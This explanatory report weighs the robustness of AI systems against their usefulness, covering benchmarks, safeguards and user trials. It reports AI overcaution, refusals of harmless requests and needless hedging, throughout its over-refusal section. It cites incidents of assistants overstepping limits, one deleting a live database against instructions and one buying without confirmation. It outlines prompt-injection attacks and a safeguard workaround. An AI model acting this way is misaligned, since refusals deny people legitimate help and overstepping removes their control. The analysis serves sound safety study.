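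Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. In the contest-based test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 100,000 inboxes, each with an assistant that reads new messages, would succeed in about 200. The real number could be close to zero or far higher, because copies of one email are likely to succeed or fail together. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both conclude that developers should not rely on the model alone. The harness can also limit what a deceived system can do, for example by asking the user for approval before the system sends money or deletes a file.

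## What protection costs in ordinary use

An assistant that asks for approval before every payment is safer, but it takes up more of its user's time. A model trained to refuse hackers may also refuse a security engineer, and a filter that removes planted instructions may also remove the email the user wanted summarised. Some of this loss comes from the task itself, but much of it depends on how developers build the protection.

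### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust, however much data it learns from. In their example, each item belongs to one of two classes, *y* = +1 or *y* = −1. Each item has one strong feature, which equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise, and *n* weak features, each equal to *ηy* plus random noise of size 1, where *η* is small.

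Suppose *n* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time, because most of the noise cancels out. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, turns *ηy* into −*ηy*, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

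Against this attacker, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − *q* has robust accuracy of at most

*q* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

A hypothetical spam filter shows where the 19 comes from. Suppose 95% of legitimate emails come from people in the user's address book and 95% of spam comes from strangers. The sender is the strong feature, and the words are the weak ones, which a spammer can adjust until spam reads like legitimate mail. Disguised spam from a stranger then looks exactly like a legitimate email from a stranger. Legitimate emails from strangers make up 5% of legitimate mail, so a filter that may block only 1% of legitimate mail can block at most one in five of them. Because the two look the same, it can also block at most one in five disguised spam emails from strangers, or 19% of all spam.

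A filter that uses only the sender classifies 95% of emails correctly, with or without an attack. Suppose another filter classifies 99% of unaltered emails correctly, but only 19% of those altered by attackers. If all mistakes matter equally, the sender-only filter is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than 5% of emails.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real classes need not overlap like this. In four standard image collections, they measured how far each picture was from the nearest picture of another class. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distance was at least three times the size of a typical attack. If classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class will be right about any picture an attacker moves by less than *r*, because the picture is still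 closer to its own class than to any other.

Such a classifier exists in principle, but the training methods that Yang and colleagues tried fell far short of it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%. Many adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers showed a similar loss in their negative relative robustness. Better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, combining one robust training method with a standard technique against overfitting cut that loss from 4.0 to 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier may exist even when no program can learn it from the available data.

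The numbers in this debate don't apply to language models, because a planted instruction is very different from a tiny change to thousands of pixels. A loss of accuracy also isn't inevitable. When Howe and colleagues trained language models on attacks, accuracy on ordinary items usually stayed the same or improved.

The idea of overlapping classes does apply to language models, because a harmless request and a harmful one can read the same. A security engineer and a thief can ask for help finding flaws in a program in exactly the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. No amount of training on the text can separate identical requests, so the developer has to choose whether the system will more often refuse harmless requests or answer harmful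 ones.

### Refusing harmless requests

The more visible mistake is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. Two older tests for over-refusal are still in use: XSTest, which pairs safe requests with similarly worded unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that look unsafe.

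In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on these and two other sets. The table shows some of their OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave many unsafe answers. But this comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that a developer can make one model stricter without making it less useful.

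Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a test of models working as coding agents. The models received 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, ten times each.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Success on permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.2% | 94.8% |
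| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.2% | 89.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious requests than its predecessor, but its failure rate on permitted ones tripled, from 2.7% to 8.4%. That rise amounts to only three or four of the 61 requests, so its exact size is uncertain. Mythos 5 did much better than Sonnet 5 on permitted requests and was only about 2 points worse on malicious ones, which suggests that a model can be well protected without failing as many permitted requests as Sonnet 5 did. General ability doesn't seem to fully explain Mythos 5's result, since Mythos Preview is also very capable and had the lowest success rate on permitted requests.

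Over-refusal is much rarer in ordinary conversation. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when it had no added instructions. Adding the instructions from the Claude.ai app cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response from 3.35% to 0.80%, but raised over-refusal to 1.54%. Since the model was the same, this is fairly direct evidence of a trade-off.

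Whether the instructions are worth using depends on who uses the app and how serious the prevented harm is. If harmless sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1 (an invented ratio), the instructions cause about 37 needless refusals for every harmful response they prevent. That many refusals may be justified to prevent serious violence, but not to prevent mildly offensive text.

A model can also be too cautious without refusing anything. In a test of social bias, Sonnet 5 often answered "cannot be determined" when the passage clearly gave the answer. Its accuracy on such questions was 72.4%, compared with 88.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

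Developers can easily miss unnecessary refusals if they test only on ordinary questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences that caused refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding items. But on XSTest, one raised the refusal rate from 12.2% to 20.6% and the other raised it to 28.3%. Unnecessary refusals are also common in some newer kinds of model. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that listen to audio, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries that seemed harmful.

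### Claude Fable 5's filters

A developer can also add filters without changing the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters were separate AI systems that checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a filter flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic deliberately made the filters broader than necessary and sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

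How often this happened depended on the type of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects figures from independent testers, and the table shows them alongside Anthropic's own.

| Where | How often the filters stepped in |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's early usage data | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
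| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The rate varies so much with the type of work that few users experience the average of under 5%. A novelist might never notice the filters, while a biologist might rarely reach Fable 5.

The amount of usefulness lost also depended on what happened after a filter flagged a request. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they turned on an automatic switch to Opus 4.8. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% with the switch on and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 evidently answered most of the flagged questions correctly, so the switch prevented most of the loss for this kind of question.

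Switching to the older model is less helpful for users who need the newer model's extra ability. In another system card, Anthropic reports that the filters made Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, so someone defending a company's network gained little from the upgrade. Switching can also make a system easier to attack. In Anthropic's coding tests with safeguards on, planted instructions succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, and in 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

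Users can work around a filter more easily if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced AI models, but then decided to make them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". A developer who doesn't know about such a restriction could waste days looking for a fault in their own software.

In late June, Anthropic added a filter to block a method that Amazon researchers had used to get around the existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

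In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the improvement was for everyday health questions, clinical work and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

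These reductions suggest that crude filters caused many of the original false alarms. They don't show that the filters became more accurate overall, because a developer can reduce false alarms just by flagging fewer requests. Anthropic checked that the new biology filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't report in its announcement how many the filter missed before and after the change.

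Checking requests in two stages is one way to reduce false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how Claude Opus 5 uses a quick check of the model's internal activity on every request, and a second check only on requests the first one flags. If the first check flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms a tenth of those, the system blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests. But a harmful request gets through if either check misses it.

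### Limiting what a tool-using system can do

Filters against planted instructions can reduce a system's usefulness much more, because a false alarm may remove information that the system needs. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with PIGuard, one such filter. A fixed attack succeeded in under 10% of cases without the filter and in none with it, but an attacker that adapted its text still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter on. Even when nobody was attacking, the filter cut task utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

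Defences sometimes help the model complete its tasks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), GPT-4o completed 60.9% of its tasks under attack with no defence, 32.0% with a detector, and 69.9% when the harness repeated the user's request, probably because the reminder kept the model on its task. No defence could have reached 100%, because in some tasks the attacker's text had replaced information the model needed, such as the contents of a bill. The results also depend on the model, as INFUSE found with its five defences.

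Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes believe an attacker, and to limit what can happen next. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that takes this approach. Suppose a user writes "Send Anna the report she asked for in her last email."

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Anna's last email, work out which report she wants, find that report and send it to her.
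2. A second model reads the email and extracts the name of the report. It has no tools, so instructions planted in the email can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks a set of rules, such as one against sending a confidential file to an address that came from an email.

An attacker can still make the second model extract the wrong report name, but can't add a step to the program. CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without protection. This 7-point loss is much smaller than PIGuard's 35-point loss on DeepSeek, although the two experiments used different models.

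Protection is harder when a task's steps depend on what the system reads. If the user writes "Do everything on the to-do list Anna sent me", nobody can write the full program before reading the list. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that compares 41 works on defences, finds that most can't support tasks like this. Some can if a person steps in, which uses up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

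These open-ended tasks are also where protection matters most. When *AutoDojo* attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash on banking tasks, it succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user had left the choice of action open, but in only 13.9% where the user had specified everything. A company can therefore reduce its risk by writing more precise requests, though this makes more work for its staff.

Protection can also slow a system down. *AttriGuard* (2026) tries to work out whether each tool call results from the user's request or from outside text. With it, tasks took about 32 to 41 seconds, roughly three times as long as with no defence, though designs that isolate untrusted text more heavily took far longer. This delay would annoy a customer waiting in a chat window but hardly matters for a report due tomorrow.

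### When protection adds usefulness

All these comparisons are between a protected system and an unprotected one, but in practice the alternative to a protected system may be no system at all. A sensible company won't give an assistant access to its bank account if a stranger could empty the account by sending the assistant an email.

Suppose each completed task saves a company $2, one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and a successful attack costs $10,000. These invented figures show how a protection that lowers task utility can still make a system worth using:

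| | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeed | Saving per task | Expected loss per task | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90% | 50% | $1.80 | $5.00 | −$3.20 |
| Protection | 80% | 2% | $1.60 | $0.20 | $1.40 |

The protected system completes fewer tasks, but it is the only one the company should use. The unprotected system would be the better choice if attacks were rare enough or did little damage. An assistant that only suggests restaurants probably doesn't need to give up 10 points of task utility for security.

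Anthropic makes the same argument for Fable 5's filters. It says waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. If so, the right comparison for the filtered model is Opus 4.8, which users already had. People whose sessions never triggered a filter got the full improvement immediately, and even a biologist whose requests all went to Opus 4.8 was little worse off than before.

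The argument depends on Anthropic's own account of what it would otherwise have done. It also gives a developer an easy way to defend any filter, even a clumsy one. But events soon after the launch support the general point that access can depend on protection. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, with the new filter in place. Anthropic argues that the reported method exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Even so, users lost far more access in those weeks because of doubts about the safeguards than they had lost because of the filters.

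Developers can also block fewer legitimate requests by verifying who is asking. A request to study a toxin may read the same whether it comes from a drug researcher or a poisoner, but a verified job at a hospital is evidence that the text doesn't contain. Anthropic now has a programme that gives verified life scientists access to models with looser biology filters. Verification adds a strong feature, in the terms of Tsipras and colleagues, but only for people who can prove where they work, and an attacker could still steal a scientist's account.

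## Evidence from deployed systems, paid work and trials with users

Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how often a system fails in real use, which companies rarely publish. Outsiders have to rely on news of individual failures, tests on real paid work, and trials in which people use the models. Together these show that AI systems have become much more useful for some kinds of work, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

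### Failures in real products

Rabanser and colleagues mention three well-known failures. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, which used websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City's government gave businesses illegal advice.

All of these failures happened without an attacker, and they call for different remedies. Replit's harness could have denied the model permission to delete live data. Ordinary software could have held Operator's purchase until the user clicked a button to approve it. Neither remedy would have helped the city's chatbot, which took no actions but had to give correct answers.

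Less dramatic failures appear in developers' bug reports, which Zhou and colleagues used to choose the faults in *AgentRobustBench*. In one report, a user's typing error carried over into a tool name, no tool had that name, and the program crashed. In another, the software had no default time limit, so a system could wait indefinitely for a slow tool. In a third, two servers offered tools with the same name and the program froze. A better model might have corrected the typing error, but it wouldn't fix the other two faults, which are in the harness.

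Planted instructions have also worked in real products. In 2025, the company Aim Security showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Many such reports come from researchers who look for weaknesses and warn the product's maker. These reports show that an attack was possible in a product people were using, but not that criminals ever tried it.

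Lists of incidents are useful for finding out what can go wrong. They are much less useful for judging whether failures are becoming rarer, because the number of reports depends on three things:

reported failures = *N* × *p* × *d*

Reports of failures can increase even when a system becomes more reliable, because their number depends on how much people use the system and what share of failures they notice and report, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses, people use it a million times a year, and they report a tenth of its failures. They will make about 10 reports a year. If a new version fails half as often but people use it ten times as much, they will make about 50, if they still report a tenth of failures.

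The share of failures that people report also varies by type. Anyone would notice a missing database, but a user may never find out that an assistant left an urgent message out of a summary. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about failures that only they can see. People also rarely report successes, such as an assistant booking the right flight.

In a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including wrong answers and the work of checking them. A survey can't supply the missing failure rate, though, because people can only complain about the failures they notice.

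### Freelance projects

Tests on paid work can supply a failure rate because the testers record every attempt. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from professionals, mostly freelancers who sold samples of their earlier work. The projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

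An AI system receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three evaluators compare this work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

In October 2025, the best system, Manus, passed on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). In its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported that the model passed on 41.3%, or about 99 projects if the total is unchanged, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%. Memorised answers probably explain little of the rise, because Mazeika and colleagues keep all but 10 of the projects private.

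The difference for a client could be large. Evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a delivery. Suppose a client lets an AI system try every project, spends 11.4 minutes checking the result, and hires a freelancer if it fails. On an 11.5-hour project, the expected saving is

automation rate × 690 minutes

That is 17 minutes of a person's work at a 2.5% success rate, barely more than the check takes, and 285 minutes, or nearly five hours, at 41.3%. So a system that fails on most projects can still save a lot of work if checking is quick, even when nobody can tell in advance which projects it will fail.

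This calculation is probably too generous. The evaluators had the professional's version beside them, which a client wouldn't have, and AI systems may pass mostly on small jobs. The six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, or about $287 each, whereas the average project cost $633.

The evaluators' judgements also matter more now than they did in 2025. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly every delivery fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the deliveries at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). If they each accepted 41% at random, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so agreement on the newest systems would be a much better test of the judging. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the deliveries become more complex.

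### Brittle or unskilled?

A system can fail a project because it lacks the skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't apply it dependably. The second kind of failure is what people usually mean by brittleness. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the defects that evaluators described in about 400 evaluations of the 2025 systems:

| Defect | Share of deliveries |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
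| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent files | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one delivery can have several defects. Poor quality, such as childlike drawings made of basic shapes, mostly suggests a lack of skill. A corrupted file looks more like brittleness, since a system that can make a file can usually make one that opens.

The other two defects, incomplete and inconsistent work, are harder to classify. Some systems delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. They may have stopped too early or been unable to make a longer one. The table therefore doesn't show how common brittleness was. It affected 17.6% of deliveries if only corrupted files count, but the share could be as high as 68% if incomplete and inconsistent work counts too.

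Mazeika and colleagues add the explanation that many systems couldn't check their own work and fix their mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game. This blurs the distinction further, because checking is itself a skill and a system without it will look brittle.

Repeated runs would give a clearer answer. A system that fails a project ten times out of ten probably lacks the skill, while one that passes three times out of ten has the skill but not the consistency. No such breakdown seems to be available for the 59% of projects that Fable 5.2 still fails. The 2025 table may describe those failures badly, because a model that passes so many more projects has presumably stopped making many of the cruder mistakes.

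The index also contains few of the difficulties that robustness tests cover. Each brief has enough information to complete the project, nobody plants misleading instructions, and the index leaves out work that requires talking to the client. The rise to 41.3% therefore probably comes more from skill and self-checking than from better handling of faulty or hostile inputs.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. This doesn't contradict the freelance result. A model's report can fall short of an employer's standard and still save an employee a day's work, so a pass-or-fail standard is a poor measure of how much a model helps.

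### Members of the public with medical questions

Tests of finished work leave out the user, who can catch the model's mistakes but can also omit a vital fact or ignore good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much users affect the results, with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant then imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

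The study randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when alone |
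|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models did far worse than the models alone. In each group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of final responses named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the groups that used one. There was no significant difference on the course of action, which is arguably the more important result because a patient who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the illness.

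The table shows roughly where the knowledge was lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. This 26-point drop occurred mainly because the models didn't get the information they needed. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points.

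Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the participant added more later. The models also made it hard to pick out the right suggestion, offering an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

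Some of the failures were failures of robustness. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The small difference in wording had changed the advice, and the bad advice could have killed a real patient. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case, and 30 conversations are too few to show how often wording mattered. Leaving out half the symptoms is a different problem, because even a perfectly robust model can't use facts that nobody gives it, although it can ask for them, as doctors do.

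The study is also one of the few to check whether test scores predict results with real users. Bean and colleagues selected 236 exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios, compared each model's score with its users' results, and found the two largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%.

When another language model replaced the participants, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the real participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their results for naming conditions were unrelated to those of the real participants. A developer who tests a medical assistant only on simulated patients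 could easily release one that doesn't help real people.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so their results are for older models. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether patients will benefit. A current model may well ask better questions and give one clear recommendation, but only another trial with people could confirm that, because the older models also did very well on tests.

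### Experienced developers

The research group METR (2026), which studies what AI systems can do, reports that AI slowed experienced software developers down in early 2025, even though developers would seem much better placed to benefit because they know their subject and can test the result. They worked on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

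The developers didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. According to a later METR report, they overestimated the time it saved them by 40 percentage points on average. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers' estimates correspond to about 79. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but they mistook it for a speedup, which is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much time AI saves them.

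METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include zero effect.

The true saving was probably larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

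The choice of which tasks to submit can greatly change the measured saving. In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 5% less with it, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If the developer submits all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of about 50%. If the developer holds back the big task, the measured saving is 5%.

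Many developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while waiting for an agent to finish, so the times they recorded for tasks were no longer very informative. METR concluded that the experiment was an unreliable measure of AI's current effect and decided to redesign it.

Surveys avoid these difficulties but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the added *value* were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. One reason may be that people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an attractive but unnecessary dashboard. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier mistake may have made them more realistic, or too cautious.

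METR's newest study design compares two AI models rather than work with and without AI, because people now resist working without it. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them worked on speeding up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

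This is better evidence than any comparison of test scores that a newer model makes people more productive, because only the model changed. But it is a pilot on a single task, and bad suggestions did little harm because participants could measure the program's running time after each change. Errors can take much longer to find in other work, such as legal drafting, where a lawyer may not discover a bad clause from a model for years.

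### From more code to more software

When developers work faster, their firm doesn't always complete more work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The firms didn't complete significantly more tasks or projects, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase in output of more than 12%.

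The delay came from code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. The agents had moved some of the work from writing code to checking it. After adoption, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

If a team's reviewers can check only 100 changes a week, the team can't finish more than 100, even if agents raise the number submitted from 100 to 123. If each review also takes 10% longer, the team finishes 91. The real firms evidently avoided such a decline, perhaps by spending more time on reviews. When review capacity is the limit, fewer mistakes could be worth more than faster writing, because a reviewer who approves a change on the first reading can move on to the next one.

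This is the most direct evidence from company records on the value of dependable output, but it doesn't isolate that value. A change may need revision because the agent mishandled an unusual case or misunderstood the request, or because the developer no longer read the code before submitting it. Firms also chose when to adopt the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long security and legal approval took, which is plausible but not equivalent to choosing the firms at random.

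### Ordinary questions about voting

Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, many people asked chatbots how and when to vote. These are ordinary questions with definite answers that anyone can look up. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline or election day.

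*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 chatbot answers about 63 closely fought races, including answers about candidates. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote.

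Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of its app. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Web search may explain the errors in the nonprofit's test. In Anthropic's own tests with more than 600 questions about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. If Claude had searched that often in the nonprofit's test, and had gone wrong only when it didn't search, it would have been wrong at most 8% of the time. Its error rate was higher, so either it searched less often or it searched and still gave wrong answers, perhaps from old pages. The first problem would call for a change to the harness, and the second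 for a change to how the model judges its sources.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on another study, in which nearly a third of the answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That is an even higher rate of problems, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because an incomplete answer can still be free of errors.

These questions were easy to understand and were not meant to mislead the chatbots. They are difficult because of a distribution shift over time. Election rules vary between states and change from one election to the next, while much of what a model learned in training describes earlier elections. Models that solve nearly all the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath can still get a deadline wrong if a legislature has recently changed it, because they can't work out the new date by reasoning alone.

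The test also measures robustness almost directly, by comparing answers to English and Spanish questions. The facts about an election are the same in both languages, so a robust system should answer equally well in either, but Gardner reports significant gaps. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) makes a similar comparison across six models and also examines how they respond when a user brings up an unverified claim about the election. Such comparisons are easy to add to a test of real questions, and they measure robustness on the kind of input people actually send.

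### Does robustness make the difference?

No published study seems to compare models' robustness scores with what happens when people use those models for real work. Zhou and colleagues came close by basing the faults in *AgentRobustBench* on recorded failures, but they did not test whether models with higher scores fail less often in real products. Bean and colleagues compared scores with users' results, but the scores measured medical knowledge. METR compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 on the same task, but the two models differ in many ways besides robustness. None of these studies varied robustness on its own, so they can't show that greater robustness makes models more useful.

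Collecting scores and outcomes for many models would be the obvious way to start. A researcher could fit

usefulness = *a* + *b* × clean accuracy + *c* × robust accuracy

where *c* shows how much robust accuracy matters among models with the same clean accuracy. The trouble is that newer models tend to improve on both. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.95, the margin of error on *c* is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated, so the researcher needs about ten times as many models for the same precision. There aren't that many leading models. Even a precise value of *c* could mislead, because companies that train for robustness may also build better harnesses.

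An experiment would be more convincing, and a company with many users could run one without training a new model. It could turn on automatic retries, or a check for contradictory data, for a random half of its customers, then compare how many tasks each half completes and how many mistakes staff have to correct. Both halves would use the same model and have similar customers and tasks on average, so any difference would come from the added robustness.

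The main requirement is a large number of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4%, the company would need about 6,700 in each half, or 13,400 in total. METR's second trial had just over 800, and finding even those was difficult. A large online shop's assistant could handle 13,400 requests in a few days, so the companies that run such assistants are in the best position to run this kind of trial.
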